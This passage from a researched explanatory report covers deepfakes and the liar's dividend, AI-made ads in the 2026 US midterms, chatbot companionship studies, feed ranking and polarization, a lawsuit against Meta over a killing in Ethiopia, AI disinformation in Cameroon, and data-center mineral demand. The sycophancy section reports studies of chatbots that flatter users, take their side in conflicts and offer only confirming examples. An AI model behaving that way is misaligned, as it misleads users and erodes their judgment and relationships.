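People were more careful about what they would say in public. The share who would post something in favor of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after a conversation promoting it. The posts were an exercise, but the results suggest that people who are privately half convinced by a claim may still hesitate to repeat it.

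### When real evidence looks fake

Besides believing something false, people may refuse to believe something true, as Paul did when a genuine recording hurt his side.

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called one version of this the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can claim that real evidence is fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. A commander filmed giving an illegal order can claim that someone cloned the voice. This can help the commander even if the judges don't believe it, because the prosecution may still have to spend time and money proving that the recording is real.

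*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability, as far as the public can tell, that a given recording is fake. Suppose 20 of the 100 damaging recordings in circulation are fake and nobody can tell which. If a politician denies a genuine one, the public can only assume there is a 20% chance that the denial is true.

Cameras can attach a digital signature that a forger can't copy, which makes it harder to dismiss a signed recording as fake. But it also makes denials of unsigned recordings more believable. Suppose 80 of 100 recordings are real and 20 are fake, so a denial has a 20% chance of being true. If 60 of the real ones are signed, the unsigned ones consist of 20 real recordings and 20 fakes, and a denial of one of those looks 50% likely to be true. That could be a serious problem in places like western Cameroon, where a villager who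 films soldiers burning houses on a cheap phone may not have a signature, and the army's lawyers could use its absence to cast doubt on the video.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares public reactions to two tweets in a case from Sudan. One contained a deepfake. In the other, a man called Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI, saying that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Fewer people believed the false denial than believed the deepfake, and many judged Ardol's claim by his bad reputation. But the denial left people more uncertain. The comparison suggests that a liar needs some credibility for a false denial to work, although two tweets can't show how often such denials succeed.

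The detection studies also show signs of this distrust. In the image study with examples, researchers asked people which answer they leaned toward when unsure. About 70% of those who had seen everyday scenes said "AI", as did 89% of those who had seen more sensitive ones. Guessing "AI" is reasonable in a test full of fakes, but people who did so habitually in daily life would reject a lot of genuine news.

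Distrust can also keep people from learning something true. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most academic economists hold. People who saw the chatbot as politically biased were harder to persuade, so the same distrust that would have protected them from propaganda made them less likely to correct their mistakes.

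Doubting a video because fakes are common is caution, not the indifference to truth that Leo described. The conspiracy experiments suggest most people will still change their minds when they hear good reasons, at least if they are willing to listen.

### AI ads in the 2026 US midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That multiple exaggerates the change because the 2024 figure was so low; it works out to about $60,000. About 90% of the 2026 ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

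The count of AI-generated political ads grew quickly in the last weeks. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) was published on 6 October. Ten days later, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) in *Fortune*. Franz and Ridout blame state laws, since only some states require a notice.

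An ad made partly with AI isn't necessarily deceptive. It could include a fabricated speech, which may mislead many people, or an AI-made picture of a wheat field, which misleads nobody about a candidate. So the 70% figure measures how often campaigns failed to tell viewers about the AI, not how many viewers came away with a false belief.

The spending figures are even weaker evidence of how the ads affected votes. They show what campaigns paid to run the ads, not who watched them, believed them or voted differently as a result. The election results wouldn't settle the question either, because nearly all the ads came from one side, so any effect of AI would be mixed up with everything else that helped or hurt Republicans that year.

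Earlier evidence suggests that the effect was probably small. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2017 study by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, which found that fabricated news reached mainly people who already agreed with it and had little persuasive effect. That study predates today's image and video generators, so it gives reason to doubt the worst fears but doesn't measure the effect of the 2026 ads. The large effects in the chatbot experiments don't carry over to the ads either, because people in those experiments could converse with the chatbot, which they can't do with a 30-second ad.

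To test this properly, researchers would show some voters an AI-made ad and others a conventional ad with the same message, then ask both groups what they believed about the candidate and how they planned to vote. They would also need to ask whether the voters still trusted genuine footage of the candidate, because an ad that changes no votes could still make people doubt real videos they see later.

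## Does AI drive people apart and lead to violence?

There is fairly good experimental evidence that software that ranks social media posts can make people slightly more hostile to their political opponents. The other late steps in Leo's argument have less evidence. Studies of bubbles and of whether chatbots replace human company have had mixed results. No one has tested the full sequence, in which simulation weakens judgment, closes people off from one another and ends in violence. Facebook posts may have led to a killing in Ethiopia, as the victim's son alleges in court, but people rather than AI wrote those posts.

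Polarization can mean that people's opinions move apart or that people come to dislike the other side more. Political scientists call the dislike affective polarization. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### Do chatbots replace human company?

Leo said that some digital environments make it seem unnecessary to meet a real person. If this is true of chatbots, talking to them a lot should cause people to see their friends less.

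Heavy users do seem to see less of other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Participants who talked to it for longer each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more emotionally at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores.

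But the participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may not be the reason. Someone whose best friend moves away in the second week will probably feel lonelier, go out less and open the app more often. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and under 28 for the heaviest user, so we can learn little from it about a person who spends every evening with an AI companion.

Loneliness fell slightly across the group during the four weeks, and so did socializing. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of seasons as other possible causes.

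The researchers did randomly assign people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. In the March 2025 version, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting, though the advantage disappeared with heavier use. According to a later summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect. That reading is safer because people given a voice also talked for longer, so comparing people who spent equal time undoes some of the randomization.

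*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison group, which the ChatGPT study lacked. For three weeks, some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while others played word games. The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. On days 7 and 14, its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others than the word-game players did. They may have enjoyed the conversations and wanted more company, or they may have found them unsatisfying.

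The trial lasted only three weeks, so it can't rule out slower harm to friendships. But it is evidence against the idea that a few minutes a day with a chatbot quickly pushes people out of someone's life. Neither study shows how a chatbot would affect the elderly widower described earlier.

### Chatbots that always agree

The chatbot's behavior during those minutes may matter more than their number. Chatbots tend to agree with or flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The tendency comes at least partly from training on people's ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. Leo had complained about it in his January message.

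The best evidence for his worry concerns personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict and then saw an AI response that either took their side or matched what most people thought. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers checked that their flattering model approved of people's behavior about as often as leading commercial models do. When the AI told people they were right, they became less willing to repair the relationship and trusted the AI more.

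This is close to what Leo described. The chatbot makes it easy for the user to ignore another person's grievance, and the user comes away pleased with the chatbot. But the experiments measured what people said they would do, and someone who refuses to apologize on a questionnaire may still apologize the next day.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bears even more directly on the claim about encounter, and its title states the result. The researchers compared an AI that supported users' views with one that stayed impartial and presented several perspectives. Two of the studies also included an AI that argued back. If friends start to feel like hard work after a week of effortless agreement from an AI, people might well see them less often. But showing that they do would take separate evidence, which the companion trial didn't provide.

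A flattering chatbot can also make people surer of themselves without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which people had to work out a rule for sets of numbers. Suppose the rule is "any three numbers in increasing order" and a player guesses "three even numbers in increasing order". A sycophantic chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both are correct examples of the rule, but they also fit the wrong guess, so they don't reveal the mistake. An example like 3, 7, 8 would reveal it, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

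Users of an unmodified chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third. The effect was small, and individuals varied a great deal. More interestingly, the unmodified chatbot behaved much like one the researchers had told to supply only confirming examples.

What happened with the number puzzles could easily happen with a political belief. If someone asks for examples of crimes by migrants, a chatbot can list ten real ones and leave that person with a badly wrong idea of how common such crimes are. Rathje and colleagues tested political attitudes more directly in a 2025 paper, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), whose title gives the finding: *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

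A sycophantic chatbot could therefore polarize a village without bringing any like-minded people together. Two neighbors on opposite sides of a dispute could each ask the same program who is right, and each could come away more certain. Such a one-person bubble would fit Leo's account of simulation better than anything that happens in a social media feed.

Whether AI drives people apart also depends on how the company designs the product. In the election experiments described earlier, researchers told chatbots to argue for a candidate, and the chatbots moved people toward the side they had opposed. A program can't easily flatter a voter and change the voter's mind at the same time, so manipulation and flattery, the two dangers people mention most often, would tend to have opposite effects on polarization.

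### How ranking can favor hostility

Software that ranks a feed by engagement multiplies the chance of each reaction, such as a like or a comment, by a weight the company has chosen. It then adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals.

Suppose a platform gives each like a weight of 1 and each comment a weight of 10. Its software must rank two posts for the same user.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
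|---|---|---|---|
| A new bus timetable | 6% | 1% | 0.06 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.16 |
| A claim that the other party's voters are traitors | 4% | 5% | 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.54 |

The insult scores much higher, although the user is less likely to like it, because the formula counts a furious reply as much as a friendly one. The system will favor hostility, even if nobody programs it to, as long as hostility gets replies and the formula doesn't account for the damage.

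Ranking substantially changes what people see on X, formerly Twitter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that users would see in X's ranked feed with the first 100 in its chronological feed, which shows recent posts from accounts the user follows. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common in the ranked feed. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and conservative posts gained more than liberal ones.

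The evidence is less clear on whether engagement ranking favors hostile posts in particular. Several studies have found that attacks on the other side and abusive language attract more engagement. But in the field experiment described next, political posts got more engagement than other posts, while hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking might therefore favor political posts whether or not they are hostile.

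### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found a way to change what people saw on X without the company's help. They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. Each time a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to a server, where a large language model rated the political posts for eight attitudes. These included dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Such posts normally made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

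After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added hostile posts for others. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than a comparison group did, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder. Three-quarters of the participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

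Each result has a wide margin of error. The increase in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The finding that the two changes had opposite effects of about the same size is more convincing. Hostile posts also affected people's emotions while they were scrolling, shifting anger by about five points out of 100, but Piccardi and colleagues detected no effect once the experiment was over.

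The experiment shows how hostile posts affect people, but not how X's own ranking does, because X never offered either of those feeds. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual feeds in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and assigned the feeds at random.

X's ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarization, but it changed opinions on specific issues. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off did not have the opposite effect, perhaps because people kept following conservative activists they had started to follow while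 it was on. People who started on the ranked feed may also have differed in other ways from those who started on the chronological one, because each group had chosen its feed before the study.

In 2020, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, switched users to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' lopsided result suggests that ranking may have influenced those attitudes before the researchers turned it off, though many people concluded from the 2020 study that ranking was harmless.

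*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested five alternative rankings meant to improve feeds on Facebook, X and the discussion site Reddit at the same time. It ran for six months around the 2024 US election with 9,386 participants. One ranking favored posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another also pushed down insults and outrage. A third showed people posts that broke political stereotypes, a fourth chose political posts likely to interest both parties, and a fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

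| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time with the changed feed | Effect on feelings, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | 7 days | Other party 2.1 warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts on X | 7 days | Other party 2.5 colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's own ranking switched on or off | About 7 weeks | No detectable change |
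| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms, results combined | Up to 6 months | Gap between own party and other party 1.5 smaller |

These effects are small. A Democrat who gave Republicans 25 out of 100 might give them 27 after a week of calmer posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers on the X experiment, told Scientific American that the change was comparable to three years of change in the United States. The comparison is fair, but it sounds dramatic partly because Americans' dislike of the other party has grown slowly, by about 0.6 points a year.

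The true effect of ranking could be larger, because the browser extensions did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and influencers would also have a reason to post differently. But the participants in all three experiments were Americans, and most of the questions were about two political parties, so a two-point change may not carry over to English and French speakers in Cameroon.

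### Do feeds create bubbles?

The data from X don't fit well with the common idea that algorithms build bubbles around users. Among Democrats in Gauthier and colleagues' study, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the ranked feed. Their feed was more one-sided without the algorithm because it came from accounts they had chosen to follow. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, making their feed slightly more one-sided. However, the ranking showed both groups more activists from their own side.

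It is also unclear whether seeing mostly like-minded views makes people hostile. In one of the 2020 experiments with Meta, Facebook users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, but their polarization didn't change. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube have found little evidence that either limits people to views like their own.

Trying to break a bubble by showing people more content from the other side can increase polarization. Piccardi and colleagues cite two field experiments that tried this, and polarization fell in one and rose in the other.

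Leo has a good answer to this. In Yaoundé he said that people in bubbles get out of the habit of meeting and talking. Reading an opponent's posts involves neither, so the failed attempts to cure polarization with opposing posts don't count against his belief in encounter. But they do count against a simple version of his claim, that people become afraid of others because they never see them in their feeds. The feed experiments suggest that people dislike opponents more when they see more hostility, whether or not they live in a bubble.

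Stray and colleagues found that people whose feeds used the alternative rankings trusted other people in general a little more, by 1.7 points out of 100. They found no change in empathy for the other party. The trust result gets less attention than the thermometer scores, but it is the finding from the feed studies that comes closest to Leo's point about fear.

### Can AI bring people closer?

AI reduced the hostility in two of these experiments. Piccardi and colleagues needed a language model to find the hostile posts. Stray and colleagues used AI classifiers to choose what to promote, and they describe such rankings as attempts to create impartial mediators. The best results came from the ranking that demoted insults and outrage and from the one that added news, although the extra news didn't make people better informed.

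Users with the less divisive feeds rated their experience on the platforms slightly worse on average. They spent about 0.4 minutes less per day on Facebook but 0.3 minutes more on X, so X, at least, can't easily argue that a less divisive feed would drive its users away.

AI can also mediate between people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues asked groups of people in Britain for their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement that each group might agree on, participants criticized the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, talking with a chatbot also weakened people's mistaken beliefs.

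Leo treated simulation as something that closes people off, a view that doesn't allow for results like these. A program that fairly summarizes a stranger's objections can make it easier to listen to the stranger. The people in these studies had agreed to take part in a discussion, which helps. Someone who opens a companion app to complain about the neighbors hasn't agreed to one, and the company that runs the app may earn more if its replies support the complaint.

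### From dislike to violence

Stray and colleagues found that the new rankings reduced dislike but made no significant difference to participants' reported support for violence against the other party. If support for violence simply followed from dislike, it should have fallen too, though the change may have been too small to detect.

Scholars disagree about how closely affective polarization is connected to political violence. Stray and colleagues cite a conflict resolution textbook for the claim that one can lead to the other, but they acknowledge in a footnote that other researchers find limited evidence for this. Many people despise the other party for decades without becoming violent.

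Violence is too rare for a survey to show whether feed ranking causes it. Suppose one user in 100,000 commits an act of political violence each year. Among the 9,386 people in the largest of these feed experiments, researchers should expect about 0.05 such acts over six months, which in practice means none. If a new ranking doubled the rate, they would expect about 0.1 and still see none.

Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. If 1,000 people each become two points colder toward their opponents, little may happen. If 50 of them become 40 points colder and the rest don't change, the average is the same but the danger may be much greater. Judging the risk of violence requires knowing about those 50, and the published averages don't identify them.

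Besides hatred, an attack also requires weapons, an organization or at least a few willing friends, and some confidence of getting away with it. Hostile posts can also be a result of violence as well as a cause. When soldiers burn a village, the survivors and their relatives abroad write about it with understandable rage. A researcher who finds many hateful posts and many attacks in the same week can't tell from this which came first. A better study would compare the number of attacks in similar districts before and after a platform changed its ranking in only some of them.

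### The case against Meta over Ethiopia

In October 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook users began posting accusations against Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. They identified him as Tigrayan, linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government, and called him a "snake". Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead outside his house. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) gives this account.

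His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. His co-plaintiffs were Fisseha Tekle, who was also falsely accused on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization. According to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024), they argue that Facebook's recommendation systems promoted hateful and dangerous posts and so contributed to killings. Amnesty is not neutral here, because Tekle has worked for it.

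Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025, as The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reported. The judge relied on the fact that a center in Nairobi had been reviewing Facebook's posts when the case began. On 12 November 2026 the court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence. The ruling on jurisdiction did not decide whether Facebook's ranking helped cause the professor's death.

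To show that it did, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the software pushed the posts to many more people than would otherwise have seen them, that the killers or whoever sent them were among those people, and that they acted because of what they read. Meta's own records could probably establish the first point. The killers' motives are much harder to establish, because men in that war were already killing Tigrayans for other reasons.

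Gathimba also claims that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals would have hurt a measure of engagement that Mark Zuckerberg had introduced. Ethiopian organizations that reported dangerous posts to the company also said it was slow to act. Gathimba's article is an opinion piece, and Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with local experts. If Gathimba is right, Facebook left the posts up for the commercial reason that Leo gave in his January message.

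The case is still a poor match for his speech in Yaoundé. Real people wrote the posts, with no simulation involved, apparently because they wanted others to hurt a man they named. AI's only role was in the ranking software, which may have spread the posts to more people. The posts would only have needed to reach a few armed men, not to weaken a whole society's judgment or shift its average opinions. This makes the Ethiopian case stronger evidence than any thermometer score that platforms can contribute to violence, but weaker evidence that they do so in the way the pope described.

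After the accusations against Facebook, an Addis Standard article from August 2026, republished as allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), accused TikTok of turning Ethiopia's trauma into viral entertainment for profit. This is an accusation rather than a measurement, but it has become more urgent now that the truce that ended the Tigray war in 2022 has, according to Gathimba, collapsed.

### Cameroon and Sudan

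Cameroonians saw plenty of AI-generated material before the presidential election of October 2025. Atabong (2025) reported in *Cameroon's Biya launches AI-powered re-election bid* that President Biya's campaign used AI-generated pictures of him while the 92-year-old was in Europe. Opposition parties also used AI-generated material. The OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, names the Social Democratic Front among the parties that used AI to fake large crowds at their events.

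A more dangerous fake had appeared in June, a YouTube video claiming that soldiers had overthrown Biya and that the state broadcaster had announced it. DUBAWA, a West African fact-checking organization, found no such announcement and concluded that somebody had probably made the video with a tool such as Google's Veo 3. YouTube deleted the video. Cameroonians wonder who will succeed their very old president, so a convincing report of a coup could bring soldiers or crowds into the streets, though there is no sign that this one did.

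People in Cameroon don't need AI to start such a rumor, however. An earlier false report that Biya had died spread widely without any known help from AI. USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency, reported that the rumor had come from a separatist group. The president was abroad and the government was slow to deny the story, so people had no better information. Cameroon Tribune's *Disinformation Surge* describes a large increase in misleading and hateful posts around the 2025 vote, most obviously because more Cameroonians were online. The newspaper belongs to the state, which has an interest in blaming the internet for unrest. The newspaper cites figures from a Cameroonian organization that show internet use rising from 11% of the population in 2017 to 43.9% in 2024.

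AI-made content and ordinary rumors need different responses. Labels and detection software might have helped against the coup video, but they would not have helped against the rumor of Biya's death, which called for a prompt and believable denial.

For Sudan, the comparison of two tweets described earlier measured whether people believed a deepfake and a false denial. It can't show whether either one led to violence.

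The documented examples from Cameroon are too few to show how common AI-made material was, let alone what effect it had. They also concern the presidency and the campaign rather than the fighting in the western regions, so they don't support the idea that simulation is feeding the separatist war.

Other explanations for the country's violence are much better established. Two months before the election, Crisis Group's *Preventing Unrest in the Run-up to Cameroon’s Presidential Poll* (2025) listed reasons to expect trouble: the government was tolerating less and less dissent, the causes of earlier election disputes remained unresolved, separatists were fighting in the west, and jihadist attacks were increasing in the north. An invented crowd at a rally is minor compared with these problems and with the fraud allegations and deadly crackdown that followed the vote.

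The separatist war is the clearest problem for Leo's sequence. It grew out of a real dispute over courts and schools, and when the separatists declared independence in 2017, only about one in nine Cameroonians used the internet. Neither online hatred nor AI was needed to start the war, though online hatred may have made it worse or longer, and AI could now add to it.

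## Which minerals does AI need, and how much of the demand is due to it?

AI runs in data centers, buildings full of computers that contain a great deal of copper and small amounts of many other metals. By 2030 data centers of all kinds could use up to about 2% of the world's copper and a little over 3% of its rare earths. Electric cars and power grids create much more demand for minerals. Africa supplies most of the world's cobalt and tantalum but only about 1% of its rare earths, so AI is linked to African mines mostly through metals other than rare earths.

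### Rare earths and the metals people confuse with them

Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements. Fifteen are the lanthanides, which most periodic tables show in a separate row at the bottom, and the other two are scandium and yttrium. All seventeen are so similar chemically that they occur in the same ores and refiners find them hard to separate. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the main sources as the minerals bastnaesite, monazite and loparite, along with some clays.

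Despite their name, rare earths are fairly abundant in the Earth's crust. Deposits rich enough to mine are less common than for most other minerals, according to the US Geological Survey's yearly review, *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). Prices vary enormously. In 2025 a kilogram of cerium oxide cost less than two dollars, neodymium oxide cost $73 and terbium oxide about $1,010. Magnets are the leading use worldwide, and magnet makers mainly want neodymium and praseodymium, with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnets strong when hot.

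Cobalt, tantalum, copper, gallium and germanium are not rare earths. People group them with rare earths because they are all used in electronics and because governments class many of them as "critical minerals", a category based not on chemistry but on whether an economy needs a material and might lose access to it.

The metals also come from different sources. Most of Africa's cobalt lies in copper deposits in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. Tantalum comes from tantalite, which miners in central Africa dig up as coltan, short for columbite-tantalite. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product, mostly from bauxite, the ore of aluminum, which contains on average 50 grams of gallium per tonne, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Germanium is a by-product of zinc and coal.

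Leo mentioned both rare earths and raw materials. The second term includes cobalt from Congo, which people may well picture when they hear about rare earths in Africa, although cobalt isn't one. The two terms lead to different conclusions about AI.

### From the chip to the backup battery

A processor starts as a slice of very pure silicon. On the circuit board around it, copper tracks carry power and signals, and capacitors keep the voltage steady by storing small amounts of charge and releasing them quickly. Some of the best capacitors contain tantalum. Van de Graaf (2025), in an article for the International Monetary Fund, also lists gallium and germanium among the materials for advanced circuitry.

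The rare earths are mostly in the moving parts. Hard drives need strong, light magnets to position the arm that reads the disk, and cooling fans need them for their motors. Optical components contain much smaller quantities of rare earths, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). Solid-state drives have no moving parts and don't need these magnets. The newest AI servers run so hot that operators are turning to liquid cooling, which may mean fewer fans and more copper pipes.

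Copper carries electricity through the building and data over short distances. Operators use glass fiber for longer distances, often with a little germanium in the core. S&P Global (2026) estimates world demand for germanium at about 343 tonnes in 2025, with fiber optics the largest use. Most of that fiber would exist without AI, because telephone and internet companies buy it too.

AI is changing the power supply more than any other part. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) compares server racks (cabinets of computers) built around successive Nvidia chips. A rack from 2020 drew about 13 kilowatts, a Blackwell rack draws 130, and Nvidia has announced one that will draw 600. At the usual 400 volts, such racks would need very thick copper cables, so designers want to move to 800 volts.

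Power equals voltage times current, so doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power. Heat loss in a cable is proportional to the square of the current, so halving the current cuts the loss to a quarter. Engineers can instead use a quarter of the copper and lose no more power than before. The converters in these designs use gallium nitride and silicon carbide, which is one reason demand for gallium is rising.

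Data centers get backup power from batteries and generators. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, by far the most common lithium-ion type in stationary storage, contain no cobalt. Data centers may still use cobalt in gas turbines. About half of the cobalt used in the United States goes into heat-resistant alloys, mainly for aircraft engines, and some developers power data centers with turbines derived from such engines. Even so, Congolese cobalt is much less important to chatbots than to many electric cars.

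### Where the metals come from

The table combines figures from the US Geological Survey and the IEA. The second column compares demand from new data centers in 2030 with world demand in 2024.

| Mineral | Data centers' demand in 2030 | Main sources, 2025 | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Up to 2% | Chile first, then Congo | Top three countries make nearly 60% |
| Silicon | Up to 2% | Quartz, from many countries | Top three countries make over 90% |
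| Rare earths | Over 3% | China 69%, United States 13% | China over 90% |
| Gallium | 11% | By-product of bauxite and zinc | China 99% |
| Cobalt | No estimate | Congo 73%, Indonesia 14% | China leads |
| Tantalum | No estimate | Congo 52%, Rwanda 16%, Nigeria 16% | China is the largest supplier of the metal to the US |
| Germanium | No estimate | By-product of zinc and coal | China leads |

Africa dominates two rows of the table, tantalum and cobalt. The tantalum figures for Congo, Rwanda, Nigeria and three smaller African producers add up to about 85% of world output (Friedline, 2026, *Tantalum*). Congo mined 230,000 of the world's 310,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025 (Ewing, 2026, *Cobalt*). Its contribution to world copper supply has more than tripled in a decade, according to the Mining.com article *Congo copper exports up 10% last year as boom extends*.

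Gallium has the highest share in the table, but African miners have little to gain or lose from it. Producing more gallium requires an alumina refinery with the right equipment, and nearly all of those are in China. The Chinese government used this position when it banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. It lifted the ban for a year in November 2025.

### How much of the demand is AI's?

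The IEA's percentages are upper estimates, and the agency says precise figures are impossible because there isn't enough detailed data on what goes into different kinds of data centers. The percentages also compare data centers' demand in 2030 with a world total from 2024. The world will need more copper by 2030, so data centers' share that year should be a little lower.

The figures include data centers that store email and films, and it is hard to say how much to subtract for those. Electricity use grew by 17% across all data centers in 2025 but by 50% in those focused on AI, so much of the new construction is probably for AI, and most of the copper goes in during construction. Attributing the whole amount to AI therefore doesn't wildly overstate its demand.

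The percentages also leave out the minerals needed to supply the electricity. A new data center may need a power line, and perhaps a wind farm with its own copper and magnets. The IEA expects data centers to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. If a fair part of the new lines and turbines is counted as AI demand, AI's share of copper and rare earths rises but probably stays in single digits.

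Other buyers of these minerals are much larger than AI. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), the energy sector accounted for about 75% of the growth in demand for copper, battery materials, rare earths and similar minerals in 2025. That sector includes electric cars, grids, wind turbines, solar panels and batteries. The remaining quarter included phones, laptops, aircraft, weapons and data centers.

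World demand for batteries passed 1,500 gigawatt-hours in 2025. By 2030, data centers may have installed 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage. If those batteries could all run for four hours, they would hold at most 100 gigawatt-hours, or about 7% of world demand in 2025 alone.

The magnets in a large offshore wind turbine can contain more than a tonne of rare earths, whereas those in a hard drive contain a few grams. It takes a few hundred thousand drives to match one turbine.

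### The copper in one large data center

The IEA's totals allow a rough estimate of how much copper a single site needs. Suppose a company builds a data center with a capacity of one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts.

The IEA expects data centers' yearly electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, an average increase of 93 terawatt-hours a year. That is equivalent to a constant 10.6 gigawatts. Data centers don't always run at full power, and elsewhere in the same report the IEA assumes an average load of 70%, so companies would have to add about 15 gigawatts of capacity a year.

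In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that new data centers would use 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030. Dividing this by 15,000 megawatts gives about 34 tonnes per megawatt, or 34,000 tonnes for the one-gigawatt site. The true figure may well be lower, because construction will probably speed up toward 2030, which would spread the same copper over more megawatts. The estimate is also near the top of the agency's range for AI data centers, which The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035* gives as 250,000 to 550,000 tonnes a year. The low end gives about 17,000 tonnes for the same site.

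The result agrees with Van de Graaf's remark that one very large site can hold almost a year's output from a medium-sized copper mine. That is a lot of copper for the people who live next to the mine, but not by world standards. Chile mines 34,000 tonnes in two or three days. An electric car contains roughly 50 kilograms, so the site would use as much copper as about 680,000 electric cars. People now buy around 20 million of these cars a year, which take about a million tonnes of copper, twice the IEA's figure for all the data centers built in 2030.

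### Rare-earth projects in Africa

Africa's rare-earth industry is very small. The US Geological Survey lists 2025 output for only two African countries, Madagascar and Nigeria. Together they produced about 4,200 tonnes, out of 390,000 worldwide. The figure for Madagascar is an estimate based on China's reported imports.

| Country | Output in 2025 | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | 2,700 tonnes | Output nearly doubled from 1,400 tonnes in 2024 |
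| Nigeria | 1,500 tonnes | Output unchanged from 2024 |
| Tanzania | None | 890,000 tonnes of reserves; in 2025 the Chinese company Shenghe agreed to buy the developer of the Ngualla deposit |
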